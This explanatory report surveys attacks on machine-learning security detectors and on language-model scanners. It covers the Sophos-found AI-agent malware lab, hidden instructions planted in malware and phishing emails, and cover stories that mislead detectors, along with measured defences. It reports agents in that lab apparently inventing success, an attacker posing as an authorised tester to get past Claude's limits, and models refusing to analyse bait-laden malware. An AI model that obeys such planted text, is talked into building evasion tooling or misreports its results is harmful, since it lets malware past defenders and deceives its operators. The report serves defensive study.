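The attacker whose lab Sophos discovered in 2026 did much more than guess. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2 June) quotes Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, as saying that the ransomware group involved was active worldwide, including in the United States. He didn't name the group because investigations were continuing.

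The attacker's files described tests against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. According to Sophos, one virtual machine ran Sophos's product and another ran CrowdStrike's. A third had no EDR software, so the attacker could check whether a program worked before blaming a failure on the security product. A fourth was the server that controlled the malware. Sophos doesn't mention a machine for Microsoft's product, but the attacker may have used the third, because Windows Server normally comes with Microsoft's antivirus.

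Several AI agents did much of the routine work inside Cursor, a programming tool. One of them, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The agents' instructions were to read articles by security researchers, pick out techniques, prepare the lab, try the techniques and report the results. Their reading included the blog of SpecterOps, the company where Chester works. The attacker described the project as an authorised security exercise, probably to get around Claude's restrictions on writing malware.

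The main tool in the lab wrapped malicious code in layers of encryption and other disguises, producing a new program each time. The attacker developed nearly 80 modules for it, covering more than 70 techniques. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that people still directed the work and reviewed it at each step, and that the malware itself contained no AI.

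The lab's success rate is unknown. The agents first reported many failures, and the saved test output doesn't necessarily support their later claims of success. Pilling told Help Net Security that the models had probably made up some of the success. Sophos doesn't say how many modules got past its own product, although it had access to the attacker's records and presumably could have tested the modules itself.

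Sophos also doesn't describe any technique as aimed at a machine-learning model. Encryption hides malicious code from both signatures and file-scanning models, so some modules may well have evaded a model. The attacker would have seen only whether the product stopped the program, and didn't need to know which component made the decision.

The find is therefore consistent with the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, but it gives vendors less reason to be reassured by that claim. An attacker can search methodically for a bypass without gradients, as Anderson and colleagues' reinforcement-learning program did in 2018. Berlin had said that the hard part was building a tool to produce varied attacks, and four years later Sophos caught somebody building one, using AI agents for much of the work.

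### Thirteen entries in a catalogue

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case as either an exercise, usually by researchers, or an incident. The July 2026 version lists 50 exercises and 18 incidents. Thirteen of these 68 cases concern models that detect threats or check faces.

| Target | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, phishing, email and network detectors | 5 | 3 |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 2 | 3 |
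| All | 7 | 6 |

This count leaves out a case in which malicious files got past a scanner on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the catalogue doesn't describe that scanner as using machine learning.

The individual cases suggest that criminals attack these models less often than the count of six incidents to seven exercises implies. Three of the six incidents fall outside face checks. In the first, somebody flooded VirusTotal with altered copies of one ransomware program, some of which couldn't run. MITRE treats this as an attempt to corrupt the data that security companies learn from, not as an evasion. The second is the set of phishing pages with altered logos, which other components caught. The third is a malware prototype containing hidden instructions for a language model, which failed when researchers tested them. None of the three shows a criminal getting past a complete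 product by fooling its model.

The incidents involving face checks have better evidence of harm, but the attackers did not use mathematical methods. In the ID.me case, the fraudster put photos of himself in wigs on fake driving licences and wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face-matching model correctly matched the two pictures, because both showed him. MITRE says he received at least $3.4 million; prosecutors had earlier put the figure at $2.5 million.

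ATLAS is a collection of examples, so its ratio of incidents to exercises doesn't measure how often either happens. It has no entry for the extraction of Chrome's phishing detectors, for Outflank's malware-writing model or for the Sophos lab. Only one of the last 33 cases concerns a detector. Most of the rest are about chatbots, AI agents and their software supply chain, where researchers have turned their attention.

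### Why a successful attack leaves so little evidence

Suppose invoice.exe, the password stealer from the earlier example, gets a score of 0.40 and runs. The product may record the scan, but the record looks like those of thousands of harmless files, so nobody has a reason to examine it unless another component raises an alert or the victim notices the theft.

Criminals also have good reason to keep a bypass secret, because a vendor that sees the method can retrain its model to catch it. Skylight Cyber's researchers published their Cylance bypass because they valued publicity more than continued access, whereas a ransomware group values access more. Criminals who sell tools, such as face-swapping software, have to advertise them, but a group that uses a bypass only for its own attacks doesn't need to tell anyone.

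Vendors see more than anyone else, and they choose what to publish. A detailed account of a failure would embarrass the company and could help other attackers. This is why the best-known vendor reports, such as those by Unit 42 and Sophos, describe attackers whom the vendor caught. Apruzzese and colleagues got their phishing data with help from co-authors who worked in the industry, and their paper still doesn't name the product.

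After a break-in, the customer mainly wants to know how the intruder got in, what is missing and whether the intruder is still there. Working out which component failed takes extra effort and answers none of these questions. It may also be impossible by then, because the investigator would need the file, the product's settings and the exact version of the model that scored the file. Models can change often. Google, for example, was retraining Chrome's phishing model every day. A newer version might catch the file, which could make it seem that the old one should have caught it too.

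Even with the right version, a low score shows only that the model was wrong, because detectors also miss some ordinary malware that nobody has tried to disguise. To show that an attacker had targeted the model, the investigator would need further evidence, such as a copy of the model on the attacker's computer or a series of test files with steadily falling scores. Labs like the one Sophos found are among the few places where such evidence could turn up.

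### How much does the silence prove?

It depends on how common the attacks would have to be. Imagine that each criminal use of a gradient-based attack has a 1% chance of ending in a public report that identifies it as one. (The figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) If uses are independent, the chance of at least one report after n uses is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about a 10% chance of at least one report after ten attacks, 63% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000. An empty record would be strong evidence against thousands of such attacks but almost no evidence against ten. If the chance of a report were one in 10,000, even 1,000 attacks would probably all go unreported.

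The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary phishers weren't using these methods in the early 2020s. Phishing is a mass business whose tools spread from one criminal to the next, and researchers have examined a lot of its pages and code. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about a skilled group that attacks a few companies a year with malware it doesn't share. Such a group would also gain more from the effort, since one successful ransomware attack can be worth far more than a stolen password.

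Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is probably still literally right. Gradients are most useful to someone who has the model and wants to make the smallest possible change, and a criminal usually cares only whether the attack works. But they were writing in 2022, when simple tricks were easy and systematic testing took skilled labour. The agents in *BypassGym* got past endpoint products in most of their runs without gradients. If criminals get similar results, they will have even less reason to compute gradients, but vendors should be at least as worried as before.

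Vendors could provide some of the missing evidence without revealing how their detectors work. When a vendor learns that a file it once allowed was malicious, it could look up the score its model gave the file at the time and publish yearly totals. A rise in the number of malicious files confidently scored as "benign" wouldn't prove that criminals were attacking models, but investigators could check those files for evidence of attacks.

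## Can hidden instructions fool detectors built on language models?

Some security products now use language models, so an attacker who can't compute gradients can still try to mislead them with instructions written in English. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such products: VirusTotal's Code Insight, which summarises suspicious code, and the AI file analysis in Microsoft's Defender. Analysts also connect general models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to their own tools.

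Suppose a detector built on a language model examines invoice.exe, the password stealer from the earlier example. The product instructs the model to act as a malware analyst and decide whether the file is dangerous, then adds text extracted from the file. Because the criminal wrote the file, the criminal also wrote part of what the model reads. The model may treat a sentence describing the file as a harmless test program as true, or follow a command placed in the file.

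Hiding instructions in a file to fool a language model is called *prompt injection*. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) compares it to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives both as one run of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Older detectors don't have this weakness. EMBER, for example, counts the web addresses in a file but doesn't follow instructions written there.

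### Skynet

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. The program's author had apparently named it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained a passage telling any language model that read the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report finding no malware.

Check Point's researchers tried the program on OpenAI's o3, connected to a tool for taking software apart, and then on GPT-4.1. Both models ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The researchers were testing an analyst's assistant and didn't report trying the file on a commercial scanner that uses a language model.

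Skynet was also unfinished as malware. It looked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine and collected some files, but it printed their contents on the screen instead of sending them to anyone. The researchers could only guess why the author had included the passage.

### Fake error messages in Gaslight

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, describes a more elaborate attempt in malware that can steal browser data and saved passwords from Macs. SentinelLABS links the malware to North Korea with high confidence.

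Gaslight's hidden text consists of 38 fake system messages rather than a request for a clean verdict. The messages describe an expired login token, a lack of memory and disk space, and repeated failed operations. An AI agent receives text from the file through the output of its tools, the same way it receives genuine error messages. The malware's author also added markers like those that analysis software uses to separate its own messages from the file's contents. An agent that treated the fake messages as genuine might stop early or refuse to continue.

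Nobody has shown that the messages worked. SentinelLABS explains what they were for but reports no test of them on a model or product. It says that none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file on 23 June, a month after somebody uploaded it. But a conventional file scanner doesn't follow instructions written in English, so this isn't evidence that the messages worked. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 vendors detected a sample.

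The Gaslight malware doesn't have to confuse an analyst's AI assistant to steal passwords, and confusing the assistant could only delay the people trying to understand the malware. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated summary, nevertheless treats the confusion as a fact and says that it enabled data theft.

### Making the model refuse

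On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages used in bioinformatics. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, reports that the malware's main script opened with a long comment posing as a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the text had no effect on the malware, whose code began on line 101. But a language model reading the file would first read the kind of request that AI companies build their models to refuse.

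Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a related sample that used the same trick. Claude gave no verdict as a chatbot, through its programming interface or as a coding agent. Gemini's programming interface also blocked the analysis, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally detected it.

In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the suspicious code when a separate safety filter deleted the answer. The model had not mistaken the malware for a safe file, but a scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would still let the file through.

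Cohen's test is the best public evidence that text written by criminals can disrupt deployed AI systems. But he tested general assistants, and he doesn't name a commercial scanner that treated a refusal as a pass. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes the trick as a practical threat to systems that rely on a language model first, and adds that conventional rules still work. Endor Labs, which published Raj's report, says it got all six packages quarantined within 30 minutes. That may still have been too slow for some victims, because stolen data began to reach the attackers' account within about 20 minutes.

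### Other cases in packages and emails

Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* calls Skynet the first known malware of its kind, but a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, may be older. Koi Security found that the package stole passwords and keys from developers' computers, and that one version contained a sentence assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. The program never used the sentence. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any security tool, but Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of it.

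According to The Hacker News (2025), developers had downloaded the package 18,988 times. The sentence probably contributed little to those downloads. Another security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package online and vulnerability databases did not flag the later versions.

Phishers have tried similar techniques. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a fake password warning with "possible" hidden instructions for AI systems. A fake Booking.com invoice the following month contained a more explicit attempt. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, its hidden text mixed irrelevant comments in several languages with an instruction for a language model to classify the email as benign.

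Such direct commands seem to be unusual in email. Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime say they see them less than 1% of the time. More often, phishers hide ordinary text. In spring 2026, one fake cloud-storage warning contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. A fake health-insurance notice contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

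Sublime's product caught both emails. Wescott, who had seen a few dozen different cases in a week, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." That is somewhat reassuring, but a vendor may never notice the emails that get through.

The company also caught a stranger email, which Scholten and Filar (2026) describe in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. Text beneath a fake document link imitated data about browser tabs, then continued in the first person, as if an AI assistant were explaining its own rules. Scholten and Filar think the phisher wanted a security model to treat this text as its own reasoning, though they say part of it may have been a tracking marker. The text breaks off mid-sentence, so it may also be left over from an AI tool that the phisher used to write the email.

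Microsoft searched a much larger collection of email for invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions from people but not from AI models. The first search mostly found flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Microsoft then excluded these emojis and found that the daily count rose from about 21,000 emails to more than 1.3 million on 9 February 2026. But the emails it sampled belonged to the word-splitting phishing campaign described earlier and contained no hidden instructions. More than 99% of the messages set off other layers of Microsoft's protection.

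As of September 2026, there seems to be no public case in which hidden instructions got a criminal's file or email past a named commercial security product.

### A cover story instead of a list of strings

The hidden Adidas newsletter contains no instructions, so calling it "prompt injection" stretches the term. It is more like the video-game text that made malware look safe to Cylance's model. In both cases, the attacker adds harmless content that doesn't change what the attack does, and the trick could work on a detector that has no language model.

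Choi and colleagues compared commands with harmless-looking content. They took 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified and added text that would never run. Direct commands to the model changed none of the 35 verdicts to "benign". The researchers then added the same false cover story to every file, presenting the program as part of a real security product and explaining its suspicious behaviour as normal for such software.

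| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The security-product story worked on Gemini because it fitted the evidence, since endpoint security software watches other programs, starts with the computer and reports to a server, much as spyware does. Less specific stories did worse. Calling the program an academic sample changed 40% of Gemini's verdicts to "benign", and calling it an authorised security test changed 51%. The security-product story also did worse on Linux malware, where many files resembled tools for hijacking small internet devices. It made Gemini rate 16 of 40 files as benign.

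The 86% success rate (30 of 35) is close to the rate at which the game text got malware past Cylance's model. But Cylance's network added up the weights of the strings it recognised, whether or not they made sense together, while a language model can detect that a story doesn't fit. In small trials, contradictory claims made the model more suspicious. Claude sometimes counted the story as evidence of malice, reasoning that real products seldom contain text that excuses their own behaviour.

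The experiment used a detector that the researchers had built, with no sandbox or signature check to correct the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model most easily fooled and probably the oldest, since Check Point was already discussing it in June 2025. The figures for the other two models may overstate the story's effect, because the researchers chose the files based on Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude may have rated some of them as only suspicious before the change.

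The change also affected Microsoft's antivirus, which had detected 39 of the 50 programs in the full collection but missed 10 of those 39 after they were altered. The researchers attribute the misses to the altered structure of the files, since the antivirus wasn't interpreting the story.

### How well do defences work?

The simplest defence is to warn the model that a file's author may be lying. When Choi and colleagues did this, the number of malicious programs that Gemini rated as benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. They also recommend checking the author's claims outside the model. If the author claims that a file comes from a well-known company, ordinary software can check for that company's digital signature and give the model the result.

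In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested a combination of defences on phishing pages. They made 2,000 imitation login pages for ten brands, each with one of 25 messages hidden in one of eight places. Without the hidden messages, every model tested recognised the pages as phishing. The table shows how often the messages led to a wrong verdict, a refusal or unusable output.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Combined defences |
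|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The combined defences were unpredictable markers around the page's contents, an instruction to treat everything inside them as untrusted, a list of the brands' real addresses, and a check on the format of the answer. The most effective hidden messages were again cover stories, such as a claim that the page was for security training. On altered copies of 25 real phishing pages, the combined defences cut GPT-5's failure rate from 52.0% to 8.9%, which was still higher than the rate with these defences in the main test.

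Security companies give similar advice in general terms. Cohen recommends sending any file that a model refuses to analyse to a sandbox, a conventional scanner or a person. Microsoft advises removing invisible characters from an email before a filter or language model reads it. SentinelLABS tells developers of analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile text away from the model altogether.

Cohen also suggests treating an attempted injection as a warning sign in itself, as Koi's scanner did. This could cause false alarms, because security researchers send each other example injections. Before the phishing campaign began, much of what Microsoft's search found came from researchers and other companies' mail-security systems.

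Defences can also make a weaker model raise more false alarms. With Koide and colleagues' combined defences, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 25.2% of 250 legitimate websites, up from 6.5% with the simple prompt, while GPT-5's rate stayed under 2%. This could be a problem for Chrome's small on-device language model. GPT-5 made fewer of these errors, but with the combined defences it needed nearly 15 seconds per page, which is probably too long for a browser warning.

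## What did vendors do when their detectors were shown to fail?

Cylance announced a fix three days after Skylight Cyber published its bypass. Proofpoint published an advisory more than six months after two consultants explained how to copy its spam score, and as a remedy it asked customers to change two settings. Both companies accepted that the researchers' findings were real but argued that they mattered less than they seemed. The only outside check on either remedy seems to be Skylight Cyber's, which found Cylance's home product still exploitable after seven weeks.

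### Cylance's first three days

Skylight Cyber published its bypass on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance. Ashkenazy had contacted Vice first, so Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, had to discuss a bypass whose details he didn't yet know. According to SC Media, Cylance confirmed the problem the same day and promised an automatic hotfix. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Cylance had corrected the scoring in its cloud by 21 July, but the software on customers' computers still needed an update over the next few days.

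Like Loeb, Integris, an IT services company that supported Cylance customers, thought the lack of warning put users at risk. Ashkenazy told Integris that he would have reported a software vulnerability, but regarded this as a "passive bypass". He added that Skylight Cyber had withheld the information needed to use it. SearchSecurity reported that he and Zini gave Cylance the technical details for a fix after publishing.

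On 7 September, Skylight Cyber published the name of the game and the list of strings, which it had previously withheld. It reported in the same update that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Smart Antivirus. Home users were now worse off than in July, because anyone could download the strings. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they couldn't check this and asked readers who had a copy to do so.

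In July, Cylance had told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw and sent the patch to customers automatically. The claim can't have been true of both editions if the September finding was correct, but Cylance may have meant only the business product.

The company had a similar dispute two years earlier, after the security firm Black Hills Information Security published a series of posts called "Bypassing Cylance". Cylance's *Responsible Disclosure Working for the Greater Good* (2017) objected that the series only showed a remote-access tool running and opening a network connection, without using its more harmful functions. This was a fair point about the evidence, but an attacker who can run such a tool has already completed the first step of an intrusion.

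### Three changes to the detector

Cylance listed three changes in its reply of 21 July. The company added tamper checks to the parser, the code that measures a file's features before the model scores them. It adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight relative to the rest. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance didn't publish the technical details, but the simplified model from the Cylance section shows what such changes could do. There, the suspicious traits of invoice.exe, the password stealer, contributed −3, and 400 added strings worth +0.02 each raised the total to +5. Suppose the parser ignores text added to the end of a file, or the model limits the contribution of all strings to +2, or Cylance deletes 300 of the 400 strings from the model:

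| Change | Strings add | Total | Score (tanh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8 | +5 | 0.9999 |
| Parser ignores the added text | 0 | −3 | −0.995 |
| Limit on strings | +2 | −1 | −0.76 |
| 300 strings deleted | +2 | −1 | −0.76 |

Any of Cylance's three changes would stop this attack, but an attacker could adapt to each. Text placed inside the program might get past a check that looks only at the end. If Cylance had only limited strings, an attacker could still manipulate other kinds of feature. If it had only deleted strings, an attacker who found another 100 favourable ones would bring the total back up to +1, for a score of 0.76. Cylance presumably made all three changes because together they make the attacker's work harder.

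Ashkenazy had expected a quick hotfix to be a simple blacklist that attackers could easily defeat. He told SearchSecurity that a real fix would require choosing the features again, relying much less on strings, retraining the model and validating the result. Permeh thought retraining would not take long. Cylance's changes went further than a blacklist, but its announcement doesn't mention retraining. Three days also left little time to check whether the false alarms on games had come back.

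### CERT's warning

The CERT Coordination Center published its note on the bypass, VU#489481, on 1 August. It expected the patch to stop the strings that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it warned that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised customers to use other layers of detection in addition to the patch.

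The warning was an inference, since the note reports no test of the patched product. Cylance's model was a neural network, and researchers had already fooled similar networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. The note says there was no known public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. Later, *PhantomCall* and other studies got most of their altered malware past research models, which supports the warning in general but doesn't show how Cylance's patched model would have performed.

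US-CERT's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert the US government emailed on 2 August, warned that an attacker could "take control of an affected system". The revised version on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says only that an attacker could bypass Cylance's detection. The original wording, which was probably standard text for software flaws, overstated the danger, because an attacker would still have to get the malware onto the computer and run it.

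### Proofpoint's low score

The Proofpoint case entered the CVE list on 30 March 2020. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives it a severity of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a number for how easy the attack is to one for how much damage it does:

exploitability 2.22 + impact 1.41 = 3.63, rounded up to 3.7

The attack works over the internet and needs no account and no action by the victim, but MITRE rated it as complex. MITRE counted only a small loss of confidentiality as its impact, so the score covers the leak of information about the filter but not the hostile emails that an attacker might then get through it. If MITRE had also counted a small loss of integrity for those emails, the impact score would have been 2.51 and the severity score 4.8, or medium.

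*CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also lists a score of 4.3 (medium) on an older version of the scale. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the case under "Incorrect Comparison", which doesn't describe it well.

A later flaw in a Proofpoint product fitted the system better. NVD's *CVE-2024-10635 Detail* describes an input-checking error that let a specially signed attachment bypass attachment scanning. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-10635* (2025) rates its severity 6.1, or medium. Here, the entry counts possible damage to the recipient's computer as part of the flaw.

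Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) calls 3.7 a "revised" severity score, which suggests an earlier score was different. It mainly argues that the researchers had copied an interim score from one spam engine in a larger system. It adds that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. These updates would help against a known spam campaign but wouldn't necessarily change the model's weights, and the advisory doesn't give a retraining schedule.

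The advisory's details are more serious than its tone suggests. It lists all versions of Proofpoint Email Protection as affected, and the codes attached to its severity score indicate that the flaw is confirmed, working attack code exists, and only a temporary fix is available.

Proofpoint's customers had to apply the fix themselves. The company recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses, which stops the scores leaking through error messages, but someone with a mailbox behind the filter could still read the scores. A second, optional setting removed the detailed scores from the headers. Proofpoint said this did not affect how well the product worked.

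### Google and Microsoft

Google acknowledged the problem that Pourmohamad and colleagues had reported in one of the Chrome studies. When they repeated their test in 2023, Chrome's detections were adding far more phishing pages to the blocklist.

This is the best documented of the three improvements in the table below, because the same people measured the product before and after. But their main complaint was about ordinary phishing pages, not pages designed to fool an extracted model. It is unclear whether Google replied to the three papers that attacked its models directly. Google has since moved the final verdict on some scams to its servers, which should make such attacks harder, whether or not the papers prompted the move.

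Microsoft's response to Dante, the language model that wrote malware to evade Defender for Endpoint, is also unclear. Microsoft does not seem to have replied publicly, but it could have changed the product without announcing it.

| | Cylance | Proofpoint | Google, on missed phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before publication | None | Not recorded | Yes |
| Speed | First fix in three days | Advisory after more than six months | Better results within about two years |
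| Admission | One component bypassed | One interim score copied | Problem acknowledged |
| Remedy | Three changes to the detector | Two customer settings | Improvements, not specified |
| Outside check | Home edition still exploitable; business edition unverified | None known | Repeat test found partial improvement |

### Why did only Proofpoint's case get a number?

CERT's note on Cylance lists its CVE numbers as "None" without giving a reason. The rules seem to have allowed CERT to assign one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes the rules in force that year, under which an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Cylance had called the bypass a vulnerability in its reply. The CERT Coordination Center was also one of about 120 organisations that could assign CVE numbers, so it could have done so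 itself.

How its analysts thought about such flaws may partly explain this. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who co-wrote the paper, had described the bypass in their Cylance note as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning. The paper discusses whether a more general flaw of this kind should get a number. Several of the centre's staff preferred to treat it as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", rather than as a vulnerability in its own right. Ashkenazy didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability either, so he had little reason to request a number.

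Proofpoint's case looked more like an ordinary software flaw. The product put scores in email headers that outsiders could read, and a customer could stop this by changing a setting. MITRE itself assigned the CVE number and scored the case as an information leak. The entry also mentions the copied model and the better-scoring emails, but without the exposed headers the case might well not have received a number either. The record doesn't show who requested it.

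### Can a statistical weakness be a vulnerability?

The CERT Coordination Center defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A malware detector is meant to enforce the policy that malware should not run. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable rate of missed detections could also count as a policy. An attacker who can push the rate far above that level would then be exploiting a vulnerability, even if the product's code works as intended.

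Flaws that aren't coding mistakes have received CVE numbers before. MD5, an old hash function, has one for a mathematical weakness. Apple's Face ID has one, CVE-2019-8760, for a flaw that Apple said it fixed by improving its machine-learning models. Apple gave no details, but a CVE number for Cylance would have covered a similar kind of flaw.

A CVE number also has practical effects. Many companies look for outdated software with scanners that match installed versions to CVE numbers. US civilian agencies have to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice usually means those in the national database, and that database accepts only flaws with a CVE number. AVID gave the Cylance bypass its own identifier in 2023, but a scanner that searches by CVE number can't use it.

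The argument against assigning CVE numbers to these flaws starts with how common they are. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published a general warning, VU#425163, about neural networks trained in the usual way. An attacker who can influence the input can force such a network to make an error, which takes from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. The centre knew of no specific practical solution. If every such model had a CVE number, the entries would stay open indefinitely, and organisations that require prompt fixes for every numbered flaw could not comply.

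Severity scores would also be unreliable. When Spring and colleagues tried to score the general flaw, they got the maximum of 10.0, because the scale is based on a reasonable worst case and the same weakness could crash a car. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019), an entry in a security company's database, rates the Cylance bypass 7.6 (high), as if it led to the complete loss of a computer. Proofpoint's score of 3.7 reflects only a small leak.

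It is also harder to say when a vendor has fixed a model. A programmer can often remove a coding error completely, but an update to a detector changes how many malicious files get through. EMBER missed 7% of undisguised malware. If an update to such a detector cut the success rate of the added game text from 84% to 7%, the text would no longer help the attacker, and it would be reasonable to call that bypass fixed even though some files would still get through.

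That test suggests treating a universal bypass such as Skylight Cyber's like an ordinary vulnerability, because outsiders can repeat it, the vendor can change the product, and anyone can measure the difference. It would exclude a single missed file and the general fact that neural networks can be fooled. The number would then cover one specific bypass, and a vendor could close the entry even if the wider weakness that CERT warned about remained.

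### Reporting an evasion in 2026

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that the practices for reporting software flaws developed over 40 years and have often shortened the time from discovery to repair. The person who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first and gives it time to prepare a fix. But machine-learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone, according to Spring and colleagues, who expected the two practices to conflict.

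Current vendor rules don't fully settle whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks has a bug-bounty programme and welcomes reports of product vulnerabilities, but as of 2026 it directs anyone reporting a "product feature bypass (false negative)" to customer support. This is sensible for a single missed file, since a security vendor presumably receives many such reports. But a universal bypass is also a false negative, so on a literal reading it would go to customer support too.

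In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Sophos offers rewards through a bug-bounty programme and asks researchers not to publish details of a vulnerability without its written agreement. Someone who shares Ashkenazy's view that an evasion isn't a vulnerability could conclude that this request doesn't apply.

Proofpoint's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the company's systems, products and services. Proofpoint asks for time to correct a problem and offers a place in a hall of fame. Testing for vulnerabilities in an individual customer's environment requires express written consent. Pearce and Landers' attack depended on sending many emails through a working filter, so researchers who wanted to repeat it under this policy would need permission or a filter of their own.

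## How do vendors attack their own detectors?

A vendor can attack its own detector without anyone's permission, and it already has the model, the training data and plenty of malware. Several vendors have published accounts of such attacks since 2019. Most accounts cover a single model, and few report that the vendor attacked it again after a fix.

### How an exercise works

The team first decides whether the imagined attacker has white-box, gray-box or black-box access. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), Kaspersky links the level of access to where the model runs. A model on customers' computers gives white-box access. If those computers extract features from each file and send only the features to the vendor's server, the attacker has gray-box access. If they send the whole file, the attacker has black-box access, which Kaspersky considered the hardest case and didn't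 test.

The team then alters real malware that the detector catches, runs each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still does its harm, and counts how many get through:

evasion rate = altered files that pass and still work / files detected before the change

Suppose a detector catches 600 of 1,000 malicious files and the team alters those 600. If 534 of them now pass but 34 of the 534 no longer run, the evasion rate is 500/600 (83%), not 89%. The 400 files the detector missed from the start don't count because nobody had to disguise them.

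Finally, the team retrains the model on the altered files, and should then attack the new model and check for extra false alarms. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, found that the benefit of retraining depends on which attack produced the examples. A varied set of examples also protected the models against an attack not used in retraining, but retraining lowered their initial performance.

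### Kaspersky's malware model

Kaspersky's researchers built a neural network "similar to our product model" and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold so that the network wrongly flagged one clean file in 100,000. At that setting, it detected about 60% of their test malware.

The researchers used gradients to choose their changes, and only added new sections to each program so that the existing code would keep working. With full access to the model, they got 89% of the detected malware past it, which would cut its detection rate from 60% of all the malware to under 7% (0.60 × 0.11). Changing only the strings got 80% of the detected malware past the model, and changing only the statistics of the added sections got 73% past it.

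The researchers then simulated an attacker who didn't have the model by training substitutes with different structures on different files and attacking those. The resulting changes worked about as well on the original, though the attack needed more steps. Moving such a model to a server would therefore give little protection if customers' computers still calculated the features.

Kaspersky also looked for a universal bypass. A single averaged section got only 17% of the malware through, and a choice of several got 25–30%, compared with about 84% for the game text used against Cylance. But this test used only section statistics. Although Kaspersky found that certain strings often lowered the score, it doesn't report adding the same set of strings to every file, as the Cylance bypass did.

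The researchers tried several defences, two of which failed when they repeated the attack. A third scored each file repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, because the scores of altered files varied more. It recognised half of the altered files, but also mistook about 10% of the unaltered malware for altered files. Kaspersky gives no figure for clean files, but at the same rate the defence would flag 100,000 in every million.

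The article also describes a network in which adding material can only make a file look more malicious. That would rule out this attack by design, but no feature could then make a file look less malicious. Kaspersky does not report testing the network.

The 89% result shows more about a model's calculations than about working malware. The researchers changed the string features without finding the actual text for each change, and they don't report running the altered files. AVID lists the case as an attack on one of Kaspersky's own antimalware models, but Kaspersky describes the target only as a similar network. Kaspersky also says its other layers would keep a successful attack on the model from causing a missed detection by itself, but the exercise didn't test those layers.

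### Palo Alto Networks' detectors

Palo Alto Networks attacked a model that detects *command-and-control traffic*, the messages between malware and the criminal's server. According to AVID, the team trained a stand-in model on data similar to the production model's, and it performed about as well. The team then used the stand-in's outputs to adjust malicious traffic until the stand-in failed to detect it. AVID gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how often the evasion worked.

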